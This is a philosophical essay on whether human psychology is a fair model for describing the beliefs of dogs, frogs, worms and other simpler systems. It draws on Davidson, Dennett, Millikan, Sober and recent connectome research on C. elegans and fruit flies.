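However, cancelling can only take things away, so on its own it has the same fault as Jonas's method of subtracting from the human case. A dog may associate squirrels with differences of smell that no person has ever noticed, and a researcher would have to add these to the description. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* makes a related point about bees, which can see ultraviolet light. It would be wrong to refuse to describe what they see in terms of ultraviolet colours just because our unaided eyes cannot detect them. An interpreter can use evidence from optics and need not rely on imagining being a bee, although the description is still in human words.

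Tests of what an animal can tell apart may not settle what its belief is about. A dog responds to a squirrel's shape, smell and movement together, and these could indicate a squirrel, a small animal or something to chase. The problem is more serious for frogs, whose behavior offers fewer ways to distinguish such possibilities.

### Agreement and language

The example of the dog at the tree comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. In his story, a dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought this showed that dogs think, since we naturally explain the barking by saying that the dog falsely believes the cat is in the oak. In the version in *Thought and Talk* (Davidson, 1975), the dog has chased a squirrel and is barking at the wrong tree. Davidson agreed that it is easy to credit the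 dog with a belief, but concluded that it has none.

Davidson approached belief by asking how an interpreter could understand a stranger without already knowing the stranger's language or beliefs. If the stranger points at a squirrel and says a word, the word might mean "squirrel", or it might mean "cat" and the stranger is mistaken. To make progress, the interpreter has to assume that the stranger isn't usually mistaken. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence, roughly that the stranger's beliefs mostly fit together, and a principle of correspondence, roughly that they mostly fit the facts. Interpreters can judge who is right only by their own beliefs, so this account uses the interpreter's human beliefs as the model for the stranger's.

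Davidson had a further reason for assuming that people are mostly right. He thought that what a belief is about depends on the person's other beliefs. To have a mistaken belief about squirrels, a person must be right about squirrels in many other ways. In a passage that Stich quotes, Davidson wrote that "too much mistake simply blurs the focus." For example, some ancient people supposedly believed that the earth was flat. But if they did not also believe that the earth is a large, cool, solid body circling a hot star, it becomes less clear that they were thinking about our earth at all.

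In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson returned to Malcolm's story. He argued that if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, it is unclear whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and we cannot ask the dog. He also doubted that the dog could have any belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow.

Stich notes that his view differs from Davidson's in one respect. He thinks that describing someone's belief requires a background of beliefs that we share with them, whereas Davidson requires a background of true beliefs. The two requirements are nearly the same for people, since we take most of our beliefs to be true. They could differ for a dog that knew many truths about the scent of squirrels but few of the things we know about squirrels. Under Davidson's wording, the dog's knowledge of scent would count to some extent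 towards the required background. But an interpreter could hardly recognise those truths without first learning them, perhaps through the sort of research that Allen recommends.

If this were Davidson's whole argument, dogs might have a few blurred beliefs. He went on to argue that having any belief at all requires language:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief. It must understand that what it takes to be so may not be so.
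2. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have this concept.
3. So creatures without language have no beliefs.

Davidson supported the first step with the example of surprise. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, notices a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now. Davidson supported the second step with a comparison to surveying. A surveyor can locate a distant object by measuring the angles to it from both ends of a line of known length. Similarly, two speakers who respond to the same object, and to each other, can discover that they disagree. He thought they have no use for the idea that one of them is mistaken until then.

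This account draws a sharp line between having beliefs and lacking them, while Stich's allows for degrees. It implies that an ape that resembled us in every way except language would have no beliefs, and that snails and week-old babies have none either.

The first step is the weakest. A dog barking up the wrong tree has to be mistaken, but it isn't obvious that it has to know it could be. If it found no scent on the oak and went back to search the alley, we could explain this as a change of mind without supposing that the dog had thought about its own beliefs. Davidson could reply that the dog had only changed its behaviour, but he would then need a reason other than its lack of language to deny that a change of belief had caused this.

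Allen also offers evidence that bears on the second step. He suggests looking for animals that distrust appearances, and reports an anecdote about vervet monkeys. Low-ranking males were less aggressive towards an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when she was behind sheet metal or a one-way mirror. When researchers let the females out, the females' aggression towards the males depended on what they had seen through the glass or the mirror. After a few such experiences, the males paid more attention to the one-way mirror than to the infant. They may have suspected that someone they couldn't see was watching, or they may just have learned that mirrors come before attacks. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence, but it shows how researchers could investigate an animal's grasp of error without talking to it.

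The principle of charity does not itself require language. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* notes that the philosopher David Lewis extended it to creatures that do not speak. On a weaker reading, Davidson meant only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. This claim is easier to accept, but it leaves open whether a dog believes anything.

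### Rationality as the standard

Dennett tried to avoid using humans as the standard for other systems. On his account, we ask what a system ought to believe and want given its situation and needs, regardless of whether a human would believe or want the same. He imagined finding creatures on a distant planet that move, multiply and react to events but are otherwise nothing like us. If they evolved by natural selection, they must respond fairly well to the common dangers and benefits of their environment. We could work out what those dangers and benefits are for creatures built like them, then what would be useful for them to know and seek, and use this to predict what they will do.

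He gave a simpler example to show that such predictions are not about human psychology in particular. If we asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The same should hold for any Martians we could talk to, since we base the prediction on thirty-five being the correct answer.

For Dennett, whether we can usefully ascribe beliefs to a system depends on how rational it is, not on how much it resembles us. We still ascribe beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a foolish one, so we can do the same for a dog that picks the wrong tree. We are more cautious when behaviour is less adaptable. A newly hatched duckling will follow the first moving thing it sees, and we say that it "believes" this is its mother, but we put the word in quotation marks. As a system's lapses in rationality increase, predicting its behaviour from beliefs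 becomes cumbersome, and eventually it is more useful to study how the system works.

Stich's and Dennett's accounts differ most clearly over a creature that reasons excellently but strangely. Stich would find it hard to say what the creature believed, because its beliefs would be so unlike ours, while Dennett would find it an ideal subject for attributing beliefs. Chess supports Dennett, because the rules and the goal of checkmate determine which moves are good, whether or not any person would think of them. A human opponent can sensibly expect a strong program to find good moves even when they look bizarre.

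Real believers are not ideally rational, however. Stich observes that people and animals fail to draw many of the conclusions that follow from their beliefs, and draw others that do not follow. He also rejects the idea that every believer must be reasonably rational. Stich says an injury or illness could radically change how any of us reasons, and we can't rule out in advance that we would still have beliefs afterwards. He raised this point against Quine, but it applies equally to Dennett.

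Dennett accepted that no actual system is ideally rational, but denied that this changes the standard. If the average game among a large group of poor chess players contained three illegal moves that neither player noticed, they would still be playing ordinary chess badly, not a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. Similarly, someone who fails to see what follows from their beliefs is open to criticism, even though such failures are common.

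That reply works well for what believers ought to conclude. It is less helpful for predicting what they will conclude, because people can fall short of perfect rationality in countless ways. Dennett himself asked what could justify any particular level of rationality below perfection as the one required for belief, and he found nothing that could. Stich better explains how we manage in practice. We use our own limits as a guide, expecting other people to overlook roughly what we would overlook.

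The dog example shows how large the gap is. It is rational for the dog to look for the squirrel in the tree where it seems to have gone, but barking at the squirrel achieves nothing obvious. We expect the barking because we have seen dogs do it. We could suppose that the dog wants to summon other dogs, which would make the barking rational, but without separate evidence we would be choosing its desires to fit its behavior, as we would be if we said the lectern wants to stay where it is.

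Rationality also does not settle how to word the belief. A rational dog would look up into the oak whether it believed that a squirrel, an animal or a furrel was there. Dennett acknowledged something similar about a mouse that avoids a cat. We can credit the mouse with many beliefs about logic and few rules of inference, or with many rules and hardly any such beliefs, and make the same predictions.

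Dennett's norm therefore lets us judge whether a system is doing well by its own needs rather than human ones, as we should for a dog or an alien. But we cannot use it to predict which mistakes the system will make or to choose the words to describe it, so we usually rely on ourselves as the model for both. Allen's comparisons are a better remedy for this than a stricter ideal of rationality. For example, if we watched what the dog did when it caught a mechanical squirrel, we would learn something about what it had expected to find in the oak.

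## Whether simpler systems are understood less well

The main objection to using humans as the model is that for most other systems we have no good way to check whether the model fits. Giving a dog a mechanical squirrel to catch would be one way to check a description of what it believes. But we are also supposed to interpret worms and frogs by comparing them with people, and according to the objection, we understand them even less well than we understand people. If so, we could apply the human model to them and never find out whether it fits.

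The premise that simpler systems are understood less well is surprising, because simple things are usually easier to understand. An engineer can explain everything a thermostat does, and nobody can do that for a person. But "understanding" a system can mean knowing its mechanism (its parts and how they produce its behaviour), being able to predict what it will do, knowing the content of its states (such as whether a frog's state is about a fly), or knowing what, if anything, it is like to be the system. Understanding a system in one of these senses does not guarantee understanding it in another. A driver, for example, can predict what a car will do without knowing how the engine works.

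| System | Mechanism | Prediction | Content | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fully known | Almost perfect | Hardly constrained | Almost certainly none |
| Worm | Wiring mapped, signals partly explained | Good for simple responses | Disputed | Unknown |
| Dog | Known in outline | Good for everyday behaviour | Fairly clear, but hard to word | Probably some, but hard to describe |
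| Person | Known in outline | Good for everyday behaviour | Usually clear | Known to the person, who can report it |

The thermostat is a counterexample to the premise as a general claim about mechanisms. It may seem an unfair example because people designed it, so a better test is an animal whose parts we know nearly as well.

### The worm's wiring

Biologists have mapped nearly all the connections between the 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*, but they still don't understand the worm completely, because a wiring map is not enough to explain a nervous system.

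Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much the map explains. They engineered worms whose nerve cells fire when light strikes them and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, activated one cell every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of cells, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

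They compared these measurements with the predictions of a computer model based on the wiring map. The model took the strength of each connection from the map, used gene activity to estimate whether the connection excites or inhibits, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs with larger predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly, but the predictions were poor overall. The model's R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The researchers then adjusted the strength and sign of the connections to fit their own measurements, without adding new connections. The agreement improved but remained poor.

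One reason is that nerve cells also signal outside their wired connections, by releasing substances that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptors. A wiring map does not show these signals. The preprint *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a cell called RID, which has few outgoing connections, all of them weak. Activating RID produced strong responses in three types of cell that, according to the map, should hardly have reacted. In mutant worms that cannot release such substances properly, the responses were weaker or absent. The measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

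These results have limits. Only 6% of the pairs passed the test for a working connection, but the test was strict, so many of the others may be connected too. The worms could not move, and the engineered animals were less active than ordinary ones. Some of the model's errors may come from its assumptions about how individual cells behave rather than from gaps in the map.

Newer models do better on parts of the problem. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, simulates the cells that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Without input, the simulated cells settle into a state that favours going forwards, which agrees with earlier work on the worm's network. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, still treats the link from wiring to behaviour as unresolved. Its simulation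 sorts the cells into groups that differ from those other researchers derived from the measured signals. The simulation leaves out signals that travel outside the wiring, while the measurements include them.

Our knowledge of the worm's mechanism is therefore incomplete, but we still know far more about how its nervous system works than about how our own does. This counts against the premise that we understand simpler systems less well than people. Nobody has a wiring map of a human brain, which has roughly 86 billion nerve cells, or has activated those cells one at a time to see what the others do.

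### The fruit fly's wiring

Biologists have also mapped, cell by cell, the adult fruit fly's brain and its nerve cord, which does roughly the job of our spinal cord. In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues turned one of these maps into an untrained simulation of 172,433 cells (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). For everything the map leaves out, they used the settings of an earlier brain model, which had predicted which cells drive feeding and grooming. Experiments had confirmed most of those predictions.

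They then connected the simulation to a simulated fly's body and placed it in nine walled arenas containing 32 sources of odour. The fly reached 95% of the sources. It reached 18% with a rewired network, in which each cell kept its number of connections but had different partners. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. Navigation therefore depended on which cells connect to which and on feedback from the senses.

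This is impressive, but the researchers wrote two rules for the simulated fly. One sets how odours and approaching objects excite the sensory cells, and the other sets how activity in the leg cells moves the legs. The second rule always produces forward steps, so the network did not have to generate the walking motion.

The tests without a body are more informative about the mechanism. Minnick and colleagues chose 15 pathways whose role in living flies was already known, and wrote down what would count as success before each test. Seven passed, four failed, and four gave mixed results. In one that passed, stimulating the sugar-sensing cells activated a cell that helps extend the mouthparts, and adding a bitter taste suppressed it. One of the mixed results came from a pathway that worked only after the researchers added an electrical connection missing from the map. Some successes were odd.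 For example, activating a steering cell on one side increased activity in the legs on that side, as the test required, but in the simulated body this turns the fly the wrong way.

The simulation also exaggerated the response to smell. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells, but in the simulation it activated 68%. To make this realistic, the researchers had to reduce the output of one class of cells to 15% of what the map implied.

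Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, explains why it is hard to draw conclusions from comparing real wiring with scrambled wiring. A wiring map does not show how excitable the cells are or how quickly their connections change during learning, so modellers have to choose these settings. They often adjust them until the real wiring works, then test the scrambled wiring with the same settings. This favours the real wiring, so if it performs better, the settings may be the reason. Minnick and colleagues did not tune their settings, but they did use the same ones for both wirings.

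Liu repeated such comparisons on three models of fly circuits under fairer conditions. Liu again found that learning works better when separate cells carry the signals for reward and punishment, as they do in the fly, and that the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing needs its real layout. But a third conclusion reversed. The real wiring from the Kenyon cells to their output cells was more accurate than a scrambled version by 0.09 when Liu tuned each wiring separately, but less accurate by 0.09 when Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from living flies. At the most realistic value of one setting, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Since real flies do learn, this failure must come from a flaw in the model.

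The fly's wiring also may not be the best one for whatever task we test. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), some randomised networks with more long-distance connections did better than the real wiring on visual tasks. The real wiring beat only the randomised networks that kept the fly's own mix of short and long connections. The fly's wiring may be a compromise between seeing well and saving material.

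Researchers can now identify which missing connection or unrealistic setting makes a model of the fly fail, but they cannot do this for a model of a whole human brain.

### The *Sphex* wasp

We can sometimes predict an animal without knowing its mechanism, and insects are reputed to be especially predictable. The usual evidence is a story about *Sphex*, a digger wasp that feeds her young on paralysed crickets. She leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside to inspect, comes out, and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the story she never learns, even after forty repetitions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this sort of mindless routine, and Dennett used the story in his books and articles for thirty years.

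In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the experiment to its origin and found that its results had always been mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but also that wasps from another colony began dragging the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on a related wasp, which changed her behaviour after four to seven repetitions. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

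The most careful study Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Anyone who predicted endless repetition would have been wrong about many of these wasps.

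Even the wasps that kept going back into the burrow may have been behaving sensibly. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn round so that they can grab the prey. Brockmann thought that going back in was a useful response to prey that might get stuck. Other experiments show that wasps' behaviour can be considerably flexible. One species looks after several nests at once, and a single inspection affects how many caterpillars the wasp brings to that nest for the rest of the day and even the next.

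Lyon and Keijzer argue that cognitive scientists used the *Sphex* story as an excuse to ignore simple organisms, whose behaviour has turned out to be surprisingly complex. This gives the objection some support, since many educated people were confident about an insect they did not understand. But their mistake came from failing to check the story, which they could easily have done. Testing it took only a cricket and some patience, and biologists had published the contrary evidence decades earlier.

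### A fly, food or a moving dot

Even if we knew every detail of a frog's nervous system and could predict its every movement, we might still not know what its states are about. A frog sits still until something small and dark moves past, then flicks out its tongue. This works well for catching flies, but the frog will also snap at an air gun pellet. Some state inside the frog sets off the snap, and philosophers disagree about whether that state means that there is a fly, food, or only a small, dark, moving thing.

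Whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends on what its state means. The frog is wrong if the state means "fly" or "food", but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing", though it gets no food. All three descriptions fit the frog's behaviour and nerve cells equally well. Philosophers call this indeterminacy of content.

If a state meant whatever causes it, no state could ever be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If the person's state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and the person would have made no error.

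Many philosophers therefore appeal to biological function, which is roughly what natural selection favoured a thing for doing. A heart has the function of pumping blood even if it is too diseased to pump. Similarly, a state in a frog's brain could have the function of responding to flies even when it responds to a pellet. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander all take this approach, but they disagree about what the frog's state represents.

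Dretske says that a state indicates a condition if, in the right circumstances, the state never occurs without the condition. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as squirrels, for example, don't ring doorbells there. He then proposes that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He saw a difficulty in the case of bacteria that live in the sea and die in water rich in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the mud, where there is little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into water that kills them. We could say that the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen, in which case the bacteria have made a mistake. But we could equally say that the magnets have the function of indicating the direction of the magnetic field, and then there is no mistake.

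The frog raises the same difficulty, since it detects food only by detecting small, dark, moving things. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature's states have a definite content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. A frog that could learn to find flies by their buzz, their smell and so on would have states about flies, because nothing else would connect all these signs. If a frog could not learn in this way, there would be no single answer to what its states are about. This requirement seems too strict, because it implies that senses that work from birth can never be mistaken. Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content at all.

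Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. The frog's tongue and stomach have done their jobs only when the thing it snapped at was food. She concludes that the state means roughly "frog food", and that the frog is wrong about the pellet. Her answer explains why snapping has kept frogs alive, but it describes the state as being about food, which the frog cannot tell apart from a pellet.

Neander looks instead at how the state arises. On her account, if a mechanism has the function of producing a state in response to something, the state is about that thing. She applied this to toads, whose midbrain has cells that respond to things with the shape and movement of a worm. On this view, the cells' activity is about those visible features, and the frog's state would mean something like "small, dark, moving thing". Her account fits well with how physiologists describe animal vision. Critics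 reply that it does not explain how the behaviour benefits the frog, since a small, dark, moving thing is useful to it only if it is food.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that nobody has found a convincing solution, although it considers Millikan's one of the two best attempts. Dretske, Millikan and Neander can agree on all the facts of frog biology, so more research on frogs would probably not settle their dispute, which is about what a description of content should explain. Neander's answer better explains how the frog picks out its target, while Millikan's better explains why frogs have this ability, and it may be a mistake to expect one answer to do both.

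Under Bennett's rule, the frog may have no beliefs at all. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he applies the rule to a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue. He expects that if we found one simple mechanism linking the fly's position to the tongue's movement, thoughtful people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" If the frog works the same way, the question of what it believes does not arise. This is the simplest answer, but we can still ask what the signals in the frog's visual system represent, as physiologists do.

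### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett offers an explanation of why such problems are worse for simple systems. An ordinary thermostat could just as well control a train, so hardly anything about it makes its states about temperature. He asks us to imagine improving it step by step. It gets an eye that can recognise people shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can then choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the draught-proofing.

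Each addition rules out another job the device could have done. A machine that looks for shivering people and orders heating fuel would be no use for controlling a train. Eventually only one interpretation of its states makes practical sense, and we can say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett compares this to breaking a code, an analogy he credits to McCarthy. A short message in cipher might have several solutions, but the longer the message, the less likely it is that two quite different solutions will both make sense.

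He concludes that radically different interpretations are a negligible problem in practice for "the largest and most complex intentional systems we know: human beings". This is a better argument for starting from humans than the idea that we contain everything simpler minds have, because it requires only that our many different dealings with the world make our states easier to interpret.

The argument favours systems with rich connections to the world, whether or not they are human. A dog can find a squirrel by sight, smell and sound, and can chase it, wait for it or dig it out, and these abilities also rule out many interpretations. Bennett uses a similar point to answer the worry that we can't credit animals with goals because we know too little about their nervous systems. If an animal gets food in enough different ways, we can be fairly sure that no single mechanism explains them all,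 even before we have traced the mechanisms.

Complexity doesn't entirely remove the problem, either. Dennett says that the enriched device has a unique interpretation in practice but "never in principle". The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that a person looking at a chair could in theory be representing the light that the chair reflects. We reject this interpretation because people try to sit on chairs, not on light. Philosophers still have to explain why this behavior rules it out, though in everyday life we rarely doubt that it does.

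### How well we understand people

A fair comparison also requires knowing how well we understand ourselves. In everyday life we predict people very well. Dennett imagines a Mrs Gardner saying on the telephone that her caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and some wine. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the drive.

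But we choose what to predict about people, and we cannot say exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use. People also make themselves much easier to predict by telling one another their plans and mostly keeping to them. It would be unfair to compare a vague prediction about Mrs Gardner's guests with an exact prediction of a wasp's next step. At a similar level of detail, we can predict with some confidence that the wasp will stock her burrow.

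We know much less about how people work. Dennett wrote in 1981 that treating one another as rational succeeds because evolution has made us fairly rational, but that this does not explain how the machinery works, which "we just do not know." He thought it likely that the brain uses something like an inner language, but warned that predicting people's behavior successfully does not prove it. Neuroscientists have learned a lot since then, but they still cannot trace someone's belief that there is milk in the fridge from cell to cell.

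People cannot reliably learn why they made a choice by introspection. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

People are sometimes mistaken even about what they chose. In 2005 a team led by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and many people gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

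We can also fail to interpret a person. Dennett tells of a biologist who got a call from a man in a bar who wanted to settle a bet. The man asked whether rabbits were birds, and when the biologist said no, he said "Damn!" and hung up. It is hard to know what he believed. Dennett thinks that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. These cases are exceptions, however, and they puzzle us because what people believe is usually clear.

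### Where the premise holds

We understand the mechanisms of simpler systems at least as well as our own. We know completely how a thermostat works, and we know much more about how worms and flies work than about how we do. A dog's brain is closer to ours in complexity, and we understand both only in outline.

The premise is also mostly false for prediction. We can predict a thermostat better than we can predict any person, and we can predict a worm's simple responses fairly well. The premise is more plausible for animals that few people have watched closely. We have a lifetime's practice at predicting people and almost none at predicting digger wasps, but more experiments would reduce that disadvantage.

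The premise is much stronger when it concerns the content of a system's states. We can usually tell whether a person is thinking about a fly or about food, but we cannot tell with a frog. However, "less well understood" suggests that there is an answer we have not found. If Dennett is right, a system with so few connections to the world may not have states whose content is definite enough to settle the question. In that case the human model would fail for the frog because it attributes more precise content than the frog's states have, not because we know too little.

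The premise is probably also true about experience. Each of us has experiences of our own and can ask other people about theirs, but we cannot ask a worm, and we could not learn from its complete wiring map whether it has any. But if a state can be about something without being conscious, as blindsight suggests, we could still investigate the worm's goals without knowing whether it has experiences.

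The objection to the human model is therefore strongest for content, which is also where knowing the mechanism helps least. A biologist could map every cell in the frog's visual system and still not know whether the system represents "fly" or "food".

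## Whether the objection defeats the human model

Suppose we grant that nobody knows whether the frog's state is about a fly, or whether a worm experiences anything. It doesn't follow at once that we should stop describing frogs and worms on the model of people. A critic who wants that conclusion needs an argument such as this:

1. We may extend a model to a new system only if we can check that it fits.
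2. To check that it fits, we need some knowledge of the system that does not come from the model itself.
3. We lack such knowledge of what simple systems' states are about, and of whether they have experiences.
4. So we may not extend the human model to simple systems.

The second premise prevents circular reasoning. Suppose someone sees a worm crawl towards bacteria and concludes that it wants food. If they are asked how they know that this behavior shows wanting in a worm, they might answer that people who want food also go towards it. That answer assumes that the human model applies to worms, which is what they were asked to justify.

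A similar argument seems to apply to people. We learn what our neighbours believe by comparing what they say and do with our own words and actions. A critic who doubts the worm's beliefs but not the neighbours' has to point to a difference between the two cases.

### The missing figure

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the difference could be. Suppose that 90% of hungry people who believe there is food in a cupboard will go to it, and 10% of those who don't believe this will go anyway, perhaps for a glass. We initially think there is a 50% chance that a hungry man has the belief, and then we see him go to the cupboard. Out of 200 people like him, 100 would have the belief, and 90 of them would go. Of the other 100, 10 would go. So 90 of the 100 people who go have the belief, and our confidence that he has it should rise from 50% to 90%.

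Now suppose a worm crawls towards a patch of bacteria. Let's assume that worms that believed the patch contained food would also go there 90% of the time. But worms without any belief might go 80% of the time, because a simple mechanism for following a chemical takes them there. If half of 200 worms had the belief, 90 worms with it and 80 without it would arrive, so seeing a worm arrive should raise our confidence that it has the belief only from 0.5 to 90/170, or about 0.53. If we had started at 0.1, we would end at about 0.11.

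The 10% figure came from people, and further research on people would not reveal the figure for worms. If that figure could be anything from 0 to 100%, our confidence could be anything from 1 down to 0.47. Someone who thought 10% and 80% equally likely could use the average, 45%, and arrive at a confidence of 0.67. So not knowing the figure weakens the evidence without making it worthless, but the average is itself a guess about worms.

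The usual objection to reasoning from our own case is that one mind is too small a sample, but Sober (2000) argues in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* that sample size is not the problem. He imagines two urns of coloured balls. Even one ball drawn from the first urn may be informative about the second if their contents are connected, whereas a thousand would reveal nothing if they are not.

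Sober bases this on a point he credits to the statistician I. J. Good, that an observation supports a hypothesis only against background assumptions. Seeing a black raven can even count against the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we know that a forest of a million birds contains either 100 ravens, all of them black, or 1,001 ravens, one of them white. If we pick a bird at random and it is a black raven, the forest probably contains the white raven, because the second possibility includes ten times as many black ravens.

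The first premise of the objection is therefore too strong. We don't have to look inside the second urn if we have good reason to think that someone filled both urns from the same barrel. But we still need a reason to connect the two systems, and the replies to the objection differ in the reason they give.

### The nearest conception available

George Romanes, a naturalist and friend of Darwin's, thought we could use the human model without such a reason. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882) he accepted that the analogy with people weakens as animals become less like us. Few people doubt that an angry-looking dog feels something like anger, but an ant's body is so different from ours that the same signs are much less trustworthy. He thought we should follow the analogy anyway, because we have no other. If an ant seems angry, we can either suppose that it is in some state resembling anger or refuse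 to think about the matter. He claimed only that human psychology is the best pattern we have for guessing at the psychology of insects. He compared himself to theologians who say that we can conceive of God's mind only by analogy with our own, however imperfect the analogy.

That comparison does not help Romanes much. A person could agree with the theologians and still have no idea whether the human mind resembles God's, or whether there is a God. Even if a model is the best available because it is the only one, it can mislead us so much that we would do better without it. In the calculation, following Romanes's advice would mean using the human figure of 10% for the worm because we have no other. We would then be 90% confident when we should perhaps be 53% confident.

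We also do not have to choose between Romanes's two options, attributing anger to ants or refusing to think about the subject. An entomologist can say instead that ants attack anything with a foreign scent. Romanes knew that actions can look purposeful without being so. He pointed out that a man with a broken back may draw his foot away from a pinch he cannot feel.

For this reason, he did not rely on resemblance alone in practice. He counted an animal as having a mind if it learned from its own experience to do something new, since heredity could not have prepared it for that. His example was a dog that has learned not to touch its meat until it hears a certain word. This test is much better than his defence of the analogy, because it relies on behaviour that would be unlikely if the animal had only reflexes, which means that the missing figure is low. The figure is probably not as low as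 he thought, because quite simple mechanisms can learn, but he was looking for the right kind of evidence.

### Shared ancestry

Sober connects some of the urns by pointing out that species inherit traits from common ancestors. Suppose a woman burns her hand, then cries out and pulls it away because she is in pain. A chimpanzee behaves the same way, and the cause might be pain or some other mechanism. Suppose too that a remote ancestor of both species did not behave like this. If pain is the cause in both species, it need have evolved only once, in a more recent common ancestor. If the causes differ, at least two mechanisms must have evolved.

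Biologists reason the same way when they work out family trees. Sparrows and robins have wings, and crocodiles don't. If sparrows and robins are each other's closest relatives, wings had to appear only once, but if robins were closer to crocodiles, at least two changes would have been needed. The primatologist Frans de Waal used this kind of argument to defend attributing human-like mental states to apes.

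Simplicity alone is a poor reason to believe something about chimpanzees, so Sober derives the argument from assumptions about evolution. He assumes that a species is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, that no change is either certain or impossible, and that lineages evolve independently once they separate. It follows that people are more likely to have the pain mechanism if chimpanzees have it than if chimpanzees have a different one. The human case is therefore evidence about chimpanzees, and it gives us some reason to think that they rarely behave like this without pain, which is the estimate we were missing.

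Sober says that this shows only that the probability goes up, not by how much. The increase could be from 0.50 to 0.95 or from 0.50 to 0.51.

The correlation between two species' traits will usually be smaller the more distantly they are related. Suppose that over every 50 million years of descent, the correlation between an ancestor's trait and its descendant's is 0.8. Two species that split 50 million years ago have each had one such period of descent since the split, so the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For two species that split 500 million years ago, there are 20 such periods in total, ten for each species, and the correlation is about 0.01. The figure of 0.8 is invented, and the calculation assumes that traits change at the same rate in every lineage, which they may not. But people and worms separated more than 500 million years ago, so under any similar assumptions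 we could learn almost nothing about worms from the human case.

The argument also fails if the two species did not inherit the behaviour from a common ancestor. Some ants raid other colonies and put the captives to work, and people have enslaved one another, but many other species descended from our common ancestor with ants do not. The behaviour must have evolved separately in ants, so human motives are no guide to theirs. Figdor warns that we can't tell whether two traits have the same origin from their resemblance alone. Webbing, for instance, greatly changes how an animal uses its toes, but not whether they are the same toes in evolutionary terms. Biologists have also found it harder to agree on which behaviours share an origin than on which bones do. A worm's crawl towards bacteria and a man's walk to the cupboard are very unlikely to share one.

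The support also disappears if people and the other species produce the behaviour with different neural mechanisms. That difference requires an evolutionary change whether or not the mental state is the same, so both hypotheses require the same number of changes. Our own case then no longer favours either answer, though the animal might still have the mental state, since different mechanisms might produce it.

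Even for chimpanzees, the conclusion depends on what the common ancestor was like. In extracts posted on the website Language Log as *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*, the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues argue that similar behaviour in close relatives need not have similar psychological causes. On their view, most of the social behaviour that people share with other primates existed before humans began to explain behaviour by mental states. For example, chimpanzees and people both look where others are looking. People may also think about what the other person sees, but that thought could be a late human addition to an old habit.

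By Sober's reasoning, if the ancestor already had the other mechanism, a single change is enough whether or not chimpanzees now think about minds, so parsimony favours neither view. Povinelli's suggestion is therefore serious, but it needs evidence about the ancestor as much as de Waal's does.

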